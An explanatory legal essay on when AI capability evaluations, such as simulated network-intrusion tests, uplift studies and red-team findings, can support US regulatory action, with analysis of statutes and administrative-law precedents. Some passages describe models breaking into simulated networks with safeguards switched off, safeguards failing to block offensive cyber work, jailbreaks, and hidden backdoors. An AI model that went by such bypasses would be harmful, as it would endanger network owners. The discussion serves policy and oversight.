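# When AI capability evaluations can serve as legal evidence for regulatory action

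## What an evaluation shows and what a regulator must prove

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Regulators are mostly interested in tests of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a weapon. Government institutes and AI companies run these tests, and a bad enough result may make officials want to restrict the model. In the United States, they can do so only under a law that Congress has passed, and most of the laws they might use are older than the models. Each of those laws names facts the government must establish before acting. Two disputes in 2026 made this a practical problem: a US export-control order in June against two Claude models made by the company Anthropic, and the court cases over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

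The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, had given the network stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models got in on every completed run, without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, and the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. May a US agency restrict GPT-6.2 Astra because of this result?

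An agency probably could not justify regulatory action on this result alone. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harm, so the runs do not show what a member of the public could get from the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is still strong, since an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on the same network. But it only shows what a model did in a simulation, and a statute will usually require proof of something less direct, such as a risk to the public or a threat to national security. The agency has to connect the two with evidence and reasoning that a court will accept.

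### Three kinds of evidence

Most capability evaluations follow the four steps described in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Testers work out how a model might cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, some consequence follows, such as holding back the release. Barnett and Thiergart worry mainly about failed tests, because a model may fail only when elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its full ability, is poor. A regulator who wants to restrict a model usually relies on a success, which is easier to defend because the model did the task, though how closely the task resembles the harm remains an open question.

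Careful testers keep their claims narrow. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

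An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without an AI model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one such study. Non-experts using one of the most advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A different trial, with 153 participants working in a laboratory, found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure.

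A red-team finding is a report by testers who attacked a model or its safeguards and recorded what they got it to do. Often they record a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The British institute and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department, reported something similar in a July 2026 assessment. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The two bodies were mainly measuring capability, but this finding is about what the safeguards let through.

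Zero Energy shows that an ability exists. A red-team finding could show that an outsider can reach that ability in the product on sale, and an uplift study could show that reaching it makes a person more dangerous. An agency with only one of these three kinds of evidence will have to prove the other points some other way, or use a statute that does not require them.

All of them involve marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already allow. CSIS says evaluations should mainly measure this, and Kimi K3 shows why it is awkward for a regulator. The model finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, but UK AISI / CAISI noted that four publicly released models had already done it, the best of them in 7 of 10. An agency that restricted Kimi K3 because of its score would have to explain what the restriction would prevent. It might reasonably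 answer that Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download, whereas the US models in the comparison have their safeguards on when the public uses them. But that argument is about safeguards and availability, so the agency would need evidence for it besides the attack score.

### Statutes, findings and records

A statute is a law that Congress has passed. Agencies, such as the Department of Commerce or the Environmental Protection Agency, have only the powers that statutes give them, and those powers tend to come with conditions. For example, an agency may be able to restrict a product only if it first establishes that the product poses an "unreasonable risk". Lawyers call this kind of condition a required finding. The administrative record consists of the documents and data that the agency had before it when it decided, and a court reviewing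 the decision normally looks only at that record.

If an agency wanted to make an unreasonable-risk finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, it would put the Zero Energy report into the record. It would also include evidence on whether attackers can get past the safeguards, what those attackers could already do with other tools, and, if "unreasonable" calls for weighing costs, what defenders and ordinary users would lose. Constantin reports that the institute tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, so the agency would also want to show that the version on sale does not differ in any way that matters.

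The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) is the general statute on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. People who come to the subject from AI often confuse three separate issues under the APA: whether an agency may use a piece of evidence, how convinced the agency must be, and how closely a court will review its decision.

### Use, proof and review

A judge can keep evidence from a jury because it is second-hand or because the expert's method is unsound, but agencies are largely free of such rules. Section 556(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA) provides that "any oral or documentary evidence may be received". The only evidence it directs agencies to exclude is that which is irrelevant, immaterial or needlessly repetitive. Strictly, the section governs only formal hearings, which resemble trials. Most rulemaking is informal, and the APA sets no admissibility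 rules for it. An agency can therefore put a company's own test results into the record, or a blog post from a foreign government's testing institute. The objection that nobody from the institute testified will rarely keep the post out.

The evaluation may still count for little. Under the same subsection, an agency may issue an order after a formal hearing only if "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" supports it. The company is entitled to rebut that evidence and to cross-examine witnesses where a full disclosure of the facts requires it. So the parties will usually argue about how much weight a capability evaluation deserves and what conclusions it supports, given the number of runs, the version tested, and the safeguards in place.

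The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be that a fact is true. Section 556(d) of the APA puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the rule or order, which in a case against an AI company will normally be the agency. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court read the subsection as requiring a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the fact is more likely true than not. The APA sets no standard of proof outside formal hearings, though the statute the agency is acting under may set one.

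The standard of review, by contrast, is how closely a court checks a decision that the agency has already made. The usual test in the United States is arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which the court asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice rationally. Some statutes, and all formal hearings, instead call for substantial evidence, which is evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, judged on the whole record. The term can cause confusion because section 556(d) also uses it for part of what the agency itself must have. Under either test, the judge does not decide the facts afresh. According to LSU Law's *Evidence*, a glossary entry for students, courts may defer heavily where the science is uncertain and the agency has had to make a judgment call, but only if the agency has made adequate findings to support its choice.

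Two agencies could read the same Zero Energy report, reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is too dangerous to sell, and both win in court, provided that each had dealt with the evidence sensibly. A judgment that upholds or strikes down a restriction therefore does not establish whether the model is dangerous. A court may strike down a restriction only because the agency explained its decision badly.

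### The reasons given at the time

The leading account of arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from a case about car safety. In 1977 the federal road-safety agency required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and it assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags. By 1981 the industry planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency no longer expected the requirement to save many lives, so it withdrew it. Justice White (1983), writing for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, held that the agency had not given an adequate basis for the withdrawal.

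Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its decision will normally fail if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. White called this review narrow. Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, and they will accept an unclear explanation if they can follow the agency's reasoning. The road-safety agency still lost, because it had failed to consider an alternative to dropping the rule and had made a factual finding that did not fit the record (Pierce, 2026, *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*).

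The parallel with AI testing is fairly close. The difficulty was in predicting how a working device would perform on the road once carmakers had chosen the cheaper option and drivers had unhooked it. The agency had not changed its mind about whether the restraints worked. An agency that cited 12 successes out of 12 without mentioning the disabled safeguards would be open to the same challenge. The omission would be plain from the agency's own record, because the AI Security Institute reported that the safeguards were off and that the results do not reflect public use.

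Under a second rule, a court judges an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order, so the agency cannot defend it later with new ones. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Commission had approved a company's reorganisation on terms that stopped its managers from converting preferred stock they had bought while the plan was pending. It justified the terms by saying, incorrectly, that courts had long placed such a restriction on managers. Before the Supreme Court, the Commission offered a better argument based on its long experience with reorganisations, but Justice Frankfurter refused to consider whether that would have been enough because the order had not relied on it.

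This rule is stricter than the one courts apply to other public bodies. Courts regularly uphold an act of Congress for reasons Congress never stated, and an appeals court may affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, as Kevin Stack notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*. Frankfurter reasoned that Congress had given the policy judgment to the agency, so a court that supplied the missing judgment would be taking over the agency's job.

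An agency that loses under this rule can decide the matter again. When the Commission got its case back, it reworked its reasoning, reached the same result, and won, in a 1947 opinion by Justice Murphy. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) that an agency in this position may explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision on new grounds, but may not defend the old decision with reasons it thought of later. This matters for AI models because the evidence changes so quickly. Suppose an agency restricts a model based on one simulated attack, and six months later, with the case in court, a harder test gives a worse result. The agency's lawyers cannot use the new test to defend the old order, but the agency can issue another order that relies on it.

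It is unclear how long *State Farm* will last in its present form. Pierce finds that the Supreme Court still applied the duty to give reasons in 2024 and 2025, once unanimously. But Pierce thinks a majority committed to the literal text of statutes could cut the duty back, because the APA says little about reasons. In 1935 the Court upheld an agency's action merely because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. If that test returned, the quality of an evaluation would hardly matter in court. Pierce also points out that the APA does not bind the President, who has directly taken many of the current administration's important actions.

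Much of the writing on AI and administrative law is about officials who use AI to make or write their decisions. In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Cary Coglianese asks whether the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could lower the ozone limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion on ChatGPT's recommendation alone. He answers no, because the agency would still need a record of the health evidence and the alternatives. The *State Farm* test applies there too. But in that case the agency's reasoning comes from the AI system, whereas in a case about GPT-6.2 Astra the agency wants to regulate the model, and people have done the reasoning.

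### Four routes to a restriction

Once an agency has its evidence, it can act in any of the ways its statute allows. If the statute allows both a general rule and a case-by-case order, the agency mostly chooses between them, as the Supreme Court held in the second *Chenery* case. That choice affects both standards.

| Route | What the agency does | Standard of proof | What a court does |
|---|---|---|---|
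| General rule | Publishes a proposal, takes comments, explains the final rule | None in the APA for informal rulemaking; the statute may set one | Arbitrary-and-capricious review, or substantial evidence if the statute requires it |
| Order against one company | Holds a formal hearing if the statute demands one, otherwise follows a shorter procedure | Preponderance of the evidence in a formal hearing | Substantial-evidence review after a formal hearing, otherwise usually arbitrary-and-capricious review |
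| Urgent directive | Notifies the company, sometimes with no hearing beforehand | Whatever the statute names, often an official's own determination | Anything from ordinary review to very little |
| Lawsuit by the regulator | Files a case and proves it | Preponderance of the evidence in most civil cases | Finds the facts itself |

Making a general rule is slow and opens the tests to public scrutiny. The agency must disclose the data it relies on and, as Pierce explains, respond adequately to well-supported criticism, which AI companies and rival testers would certainly submit. The process also gives the agency an extensive record and a rule that covers future models as well as the current one. Section 553, the U.S. Code's *Rule making* provision, exempts military and foreign affairs functions from these steps, which is one reason national-security measures can move faster.

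Most evaluation results concern a single model, so they suit an order against a single company. Such an order also gives the company the strongest motive to challenge the test, and a formal hearing gives it the means. LSU Law notes that an agency's expertise does not entitle it to supplement a formal record once it has closed, so the agency cannot add facts later to restore evidence the company has weakened.

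Urgent directives require the least evidence in advance. One example is the is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the APA's provisions on judicial review, so the company is left mainly with the claim that the agency exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. A thin evaluation may therefore be enough to support such a directive, at least while no court can review the strength of the evidence.

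In a lawsuit, the regulator loses most of these advantages. The judge or jury does not have to defer to its view of the facts. The rules of evidence apply in full, including those on expert testimony, so the company can try to have an evaluation excluded before the judge or jury weighs it.

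## Finding the statute and the risk it requires the agency to show

An agency that wants to restrict GPT-6.2 Astra because of the Zero Energy test has to choose a statute before it can know what the test needs to prove. The result might supply most of the evidence under one law but would be irrelevant under another, however well the institute ran the test. So the agency first asks whether the statute covers AI models and what fact it requires the agency to establish.

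Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can set safety standards for consumer products and ban hazardous ones. Section 2058 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code allows the Commission to issue a rule only if it finds the rule "reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury". It must also find that the rule is in the public interest, that the expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. To ban a product, it must find that no feasible safety standard would protect the public. If companies have already adopted a voluntary standard, the Commission must find that the standard will probably not reduce the risk enough or that too few companies will comply with it. Under section 2060, a court cannot uphold the rule unless substantial evidence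 on the whole record supports these findings.

The Commission can use capability evaluations in this process because it must consider relevant product data, including test results. But the U.S. Congress's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Stolen files and lost money do not count, and breaking into a company network does not by itself injure anyone. The Commission would need more evidence, for example that similar attacks could shut down a hospital and that attackers could get the released model to carry them out. If AI companies were all following a voluntary safety standard, a jailbreak might be more useful to the Commission than the Zero Energy result, since it would suggest that the standard was not working.

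### Eight laws and their triggers

The table sets out what triggers each law, how a court would review the decision, and whether the law could plausibly cover a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. The supply-chain row combines the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) and section 3252 of Title 10, which applies to the Pentagon.

| Law | What the agency must find | What a court does | Does it cover an AI model? |
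|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act | A rule is "reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury" | Substantial-evidence review | Doubtful for a model alone; yes for a consumer product with AI built in |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | A chemical "presents an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment" | Substantial-evidence review | No |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | A standard is "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment" | Substantial-evidence review | Only as a hazard in a workplace |
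| Vehicle-safety defect law | A vehicle or its equipment "contains a defect related to motor vehicle safety" | Finds the facts itself if the maker refuses a recall | Only as part of a vehicle |
| FTC Act, section 5(n) | A practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", who cannot reasonably avoid it, and benefits do not outweigh the injury | Substantial-evidence review of the agency's own orders; finds the facts itself in a lawsuit | Probably, through the company's conduct |
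| Export Control Reform Act | A technology is "essential to the national security of the United States"; or, under one of the export regulations, there is an "unacceptable risk" of foreign military-intelligence use | Very little, for most decisions | Yes for unpublished weights sent abroad; disputed for remote use |
| Supply-chain security laws | An adversary (section 3252) or any person (FASCSA) may sabotage or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a system | An appeals court reviews FASCSA orders; a district court usually hears section 3252 cases | Yes, where the government or its contractors use the model |
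| Defense Production Act, Title I | An action is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | The Act sets no standard, and the APA does not bind the President | Unclear, if the aim is to restrict a model |

Two statutes can use the same words and still require different proof. The Toxic Substances Control Act and the Consumer Product Safety Act both refer to an "unreasonable risk of injury". Since Congress amended the chemicals law in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission has to weigh them. The chemicals law does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, because it applies only to substances with "a particular molecular identity". If someone used the model to design a toxic compound, the EPA could use that law to regulate the compound but not the model.

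The workplace law also concerns risk, and the Supreme Court said in its 1980 Benzene decision that the risk must be significant. But the risk must be to employees, and the law binds their employers. Zero Energy might support a claim that an attacker could use the model to disable safety equipment in a factory. It would not show how often that was likely to happen or how badly workers would be hurt. Even a successful rule would require the factory's owner to protect the equipment, while OpenAI could keep selling the model.

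The vehicle law requires the agency to show a defect in a product. GPT-6.2 Astra is not part of a car, so the test would matter only if a carmaker had installed the model in one. Even then, skill at attacking networks is hard to call a defect, since a model that solves a difficult technical problem is working properly. A safeguard that fails to stop a dangerous request looks much more like a defect.

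Under section 2064 of the U.S. Code, the consumer product law also requires a company to report to the Commission when it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product contains a defect which could create a substantial product hazard. This standard is lower than the one the Commission must meet when it writes a rule. Under section 2061, the Commission can also go straight to court over a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe personal injury. Zero Energy would be weak evidence that any injury was imminent.

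### Injury, foreign use and national defence

Section 5(n) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act comes closer to the harm people usually fear from a model that can hack. Customers cannot reasonably avoid having their data stolen from a company's servers, and the theft may do them substantial injury. The test result would support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out the break-in. The FTC would still have to show that such thefts were likely with the safeguards on, and that the injury outweighed the value of the same ability to people defending networks. It would also have to identify an unfair practice by the model's developer, such as selling the model with inadequate safeguards.

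The FTC's cases against companies with poor data security provide some precedent for this approach. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), suggests those cases as a model for making AI companies adopt safety practices. But the vast majority of the cases settled, so courts have had few chances to decide what makes an injury "likely".

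Deception may be easier to prove. The FTC would have to show that a company made a material claim that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but not that anyone had suffered an attack. Suppose OpenAI advertised that its safeguards block cyberattacks. A red-team finding that they do not would be direct evidence that the advertisement was false. The Zero Energy runs would not be evidence either way, because the safeguards were off.

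The Export Control Reform Act can support a restriction on two grounds that require quite different facts, and the Commerce Department cited both in its June 2026 letter about Claude (Mayer Brown, 2026). One is the power to impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The Zero Energy result is strong evidence for this ground, because a model that can break into a defended network so cheaply has obvious value to an army or a spy agency. The disabled safeguards also matter less here, because a foreign government that obtained the weights could train the safeguards away. The department would still have to address marginal risk, since a technology that rivals already have is harder to call essential. It must also complete an interagency and public notice process before identifying a technology as emerging, and members of Congress asked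 in a letter whether it had done so for the Claude models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The other ground is section 744.22 of the export regulations. As an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out, it applies only to military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The agency therefore needs evidence of who the customers are, whom they work for, and what they intend to do with the model. A capability evaluation can show that a foreign intelligence service would find the model useful, but not that one is likely to use it.

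The supply-chain laws are about tampering. *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes section 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. A model that attacks a network because its user told it to has not been sabotaged. The Pentagon might argue that an adversary could turn a model inside its own systems against them, and Zero Energy would then help show the potential damage. But the Pentagon would need other evidence that an adversary could get control of the model. A test that found a hidden backdoor would fit the definition much better.

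Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the President may require companies to prioritize certain contracts, and may allocate materials, services and facilities. He may do so to the extent he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A LawAI commentary quotes this standard and notes that the broader powers are largely untested. Because the President makes this judgment, the Zero Energy report would probably be more evidence than he needed. But it is unclear whether a power to allocate resources includes a power to keep a product off the market.

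Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it does not. They read the Act as a way to secure defence supplies, and point out that model weights are hardly scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. Bullock and colleagues describe an indirect route, in which the Commerce Department would allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions. They call this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. It would also come too late for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI has already trained.

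### Coverage is a question of law

Even a good evaluation cannot justify regulating AI models under a statute that does not cover them. Until 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, a court that found a statute ambiguous would accept the agency's interpretation if it was permissible. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use independent judgment in deciding whether an agency has acted within its authority.

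A judge may defer to an agency on the factual question of how dangerous GPT-6.2 Astra is, for the reasons given in *State Farm*, but will decide independently whether the model is a "consumer product". The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 defines that as an "article, or component part thereof" made or distributed for consumers to buy or use. Whether a model that people reach through a website is an article depends on the statute's wording and purpose, and the model's success rate in the Zero Energy runs doesn't affect the answer.

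Mark and Scher explain that courts can still give weight to the agency's opinion under an older case, *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. Consistency might be a problem for the CPSC. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), its staff wrote that no statute authorised the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, although it could regulate consumer products with AI integrated into them. The Commission never reviewed or accepted that report, so it is weak evidence of the agency's position, but a company's lawyers would quote it. The staff's distinction also suggests that the Commission would be safer regulating a product that contains the model, such as a toy or a household robot.

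*Loper Bright* leaves agencies some discretion where Congress has granted it, often through a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. A judge would therefore decide independently whether GPT-6.2 Astra is an article. If it is, the Commission would have some latitude in deciding whether the risk is unreasonable, and the evaluations would again be important for that decision.

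Export law covers software more clearly than the product-safety laws do. Bullock and colleagues note that the export regulations treat software and data as "items", and that showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The regulations generally do not apply to software that its owner has published without restrictions. The department could therefore control a company's secret weights but would have much more trouble stopping the company from releasing them to everyone, even though that may be more dangerous.

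Remote use is the disputed case. People who use Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra send text to the company's computers, and the weights stay there. Export-control experts told the Miami Herald that the regulations do not control such access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the June letter as stretching laws about transfers of technology to cover mere use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, instead judged the legal authority plausible and had more doubts about the facts. The experts' objection seems strong for an ordinary customer, who receives answers but not the model, though it is weaker for a foreign employee of the company who can open the files.

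Even if a court found that the statute covered a model, it might still have to consider the First Amendment. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because they restrained speech in advance. Mark and Scher expect the amendment to protect algorithms but probably not weights. According to Bullock and colleagues, the main reason is that weights tell a computer what to do and people cannot read them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the amendment protects weights.

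### The major-questions doctrine

A court may refuse to read a statute broadly even when its words seem to allow it. Under the major-questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency decided that this could include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the agency a power that could restructure the energy market.

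Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a scheme in which companies needed government approval to release AI models. They cite private AI investment of more than $100 billion in 2024 and conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. That is probably right for a general licensing scheme, but less clear for an order about one product. If the FTC ordered OpenAI to repair a particular safeguard, the order would be roughly like those in its data-security cases, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that it would transform the economy.

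More evidence will not exempt an agency from this doctrine and could weaken its case. If the agency argues from Zero Energy that every comparable model is too dangerous to sell without its permission, it is claiming a larger power, and a court will look for a clearer statute. An agency that relies on an old law therefore has a reason to claim less power than its evidence might seem to justify. Lawyers disagree about how far the doctrine limits national-security powers, so officials may find those powers more attractive.

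### The LawAI survey and later events

In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues examined whether existing laws would let the government track and license AI hardware, the creation of advanced models, and their release. Their short answer was no. They ranked the possible authorities by likely usefulness, starting with the Defense Production Act and the export regulations, followed by emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding, and the FTC's powers. They deliberately included some unlikely candidates. They declined to estimate whether any authority would survive a lawsuit, because too much would depend on how an agency used it.

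Some of the unlikely candidate statutes depend on what a company knows. For example, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act prohibits knowingly helping a foreign state or organisation to develop a biological weapon, and the government can ask a court to stop a violation. An uplift study that a company had read before releasing its model might help prove knowledge. But Bullock and colleagues found no precedent for such a lawsuit over a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and they were unsure whether a court would accept that releasing a model counts as knowingly assisting anyone.

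The authority they ranked first, the Defense Production Act, was already in use. President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110, signed in 2023, to make developers report on their most capable models, including the results of red-team tests. Critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction, an argument that Bullock and colleagues called legally dubious. But Bullock and colleagues were defending a demand for information, which the Act expressly allows. Mark and Scher doubt that the Act could justify blocking a release, so the two positions do not really conflict. No court settled either point, because nobody had challenged the order by the time the government revoked it.

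In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same Act for nearly the opposite purpose. According to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026), he wanted to force Anthropic to drop its limits on how its Claude models could be used. When the company refused, the government instead designated it a supply-chain risk under section 3252, as the law firm Jones Walker recounts. Bullock and colleagues did not list the supply-chain laws. An analysis on Lawfare noted that the only earlier publicly reported use of those laws was a September 2025 order under FASCSA against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties.

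The survey was more accurate about export controls, which it expected the government to use further. It described an is-informed letter that the Commerce Department sent to the chip company Nvidia in 2022, and in June 2026 the department used the same kind of letter to control two AI models. The department withdrew those controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The withdrawal left open whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

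The laws that the government used or threatened to use against Anthropic concern national security, sabotage or the needs of national defence. None requires proof that a model will probably injure anyone, and they leave officials much more discretion than the Consumer Product Safety Act or section 5(n). One of them, the Defense Production Act, may have expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says that Congress had extended the Act only to 30 September 2026, and its *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gives the same expiry date for most of the Act's powers. An agency that wanted to rely on the Act after that date would first have to check that Congress had renewed it.

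## What courts have accepted as proof of harm that has not happened yet

Most of the laws that might cover GPT-6.2 Astra refer to a risk, so an agency using one would have to prove something about the future. If it acted before anyone had used the model in a serious attack, it could not cite actual harm from such an attack as evidence. US agencies have had this problem for fifty years with chemicals, polluted air and nuclear waste. They have offered courts animal experiments, laboratory studies and computer models instead, and the courts have accepted some of these and rejected others. None of these decisions concerns AI, so they could apply to a capability evaluation only by analogy, which a judge could reject.

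### Acting before the harm

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Companies that made and used lead additives argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm. The court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so the EPA could act on a small chance of grave harm or a larger chance of lesser harm.

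The EPA's main difficulty was that people also take in lead from food and old paint. It chose 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, then used three kinds of evidence to show that exhaust fumes were raising people's blood lead towards that level. The first was a calculation that an average man on an ordinary diet would reach the warning level within a year if he breathed air with 5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, a concentration found in parts of several large cities.

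The second kind of evidence came from population studies. Women who lived 3.7 metres from a major highway averaged 23.1 micrograms of lead in their blood, while those who lived further away averaged about 17.5. But a survey of seven cities found no link between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. The EPA replied that diets differed from city to city, and it relied instead on comparisons within each city.

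The third kind of evidence came from laboratories. Volunteer prisoners lived for 18 weeks in a chamber with 10.9 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, and their average blood lead level rose from about 20 to 37. In another experiment, researchers put tracers in a man's food for 160 days to distinguish dietary lead from airborne lead. They found that 28% of the lead in his blood came from the air. The EPA had predicted 29%.

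The companies found a weakness in each experiment. The prisoners never reached 40 micrograms, the particles in the chamber differed from those in exhaust, and the tracer experiment had only two subjects. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote for the majority, replied that the first objection faulted the researchers for stopping before they poisoned anyone. The EPA had considered the difference in particles and explained why it was small. Wright reasoned that several studies can together support a conclusion even if none of them settles the matter alone. The agency could rely on incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". He added that the court might well have upheld the opposite decision on the same record of more than 10,000 pages.

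If a court applied this reasoning to AI, it would help an agency whose test had to stop short of causing the harm. Letting a model attack a working hospital would be unethical, so Zero Energy stands in for a real network, much as the chamber did for a city street. The agency would need to explain how the simulation differs from a real network and why the differences do not undermine its conclusion. It would also need other kinds of evidence that supported the same conclusion, as the EPA had in addition to the chamber study.

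The companies also argued that the EPA had to show that lead from petrol was dangerous by itself. Wright rejected this too. If someone got 30 micrograms from the air and 30 from food, neither source alone would be dangerous, but the total of 60 would be. An agency might use this argument when a company objects that its model adds little risk. The comparison is weak, though, because lead from different sources adds up in the same bloodstream, while an attacker who can already use one capable model gains much less from a second. The argument would work better for a model that reached new attackers, for example because anyone could download it.

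The result depended largely on the wording of the statute. The House of Representatives had passed a version that required "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence, but Congress dropped that requirement from the final Act. The D.C. Circuit therefore treated the EPA's decision largely as a policy judgment about risk. In 1977 Congress made the precautionary approach explicit by changing the test to whether emissions "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. EU law has a general precautionary principle, but a US agency needs its own statute to permit precautionary action. The court also deferred heavily to the EPA's interpretation of "endanger". A court could not do that after *Loper Bright*, although Wright thought the interpretation was correct anyway.

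### From a high dose to a low one

In 1980, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lost the Benzene case in the U.S. Supreme Court because it had not shown that a danger at high doses was also significant at low ones (*Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*). Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA had used the workplace-safety law to cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1.

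OSHA had plenty of evidence that benzene causes harm well above 10 parts per million but very little at or below that level. The only study that suggested an increased risk of leukaemia at those lower levels came from Dow Chemical. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been normal, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 parts per million. Dow's researchers would not call this proof, because the three men had probably worked with other cancer-causing chemicals and nobody with much heavier benzene exposure had died of leukaemia.

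OSHA filled the gap with a policy of presuming that a cancer-causing substance had no safe level unless industry proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as companies could manage. An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that estimate but did not produce its own, saying only that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable".

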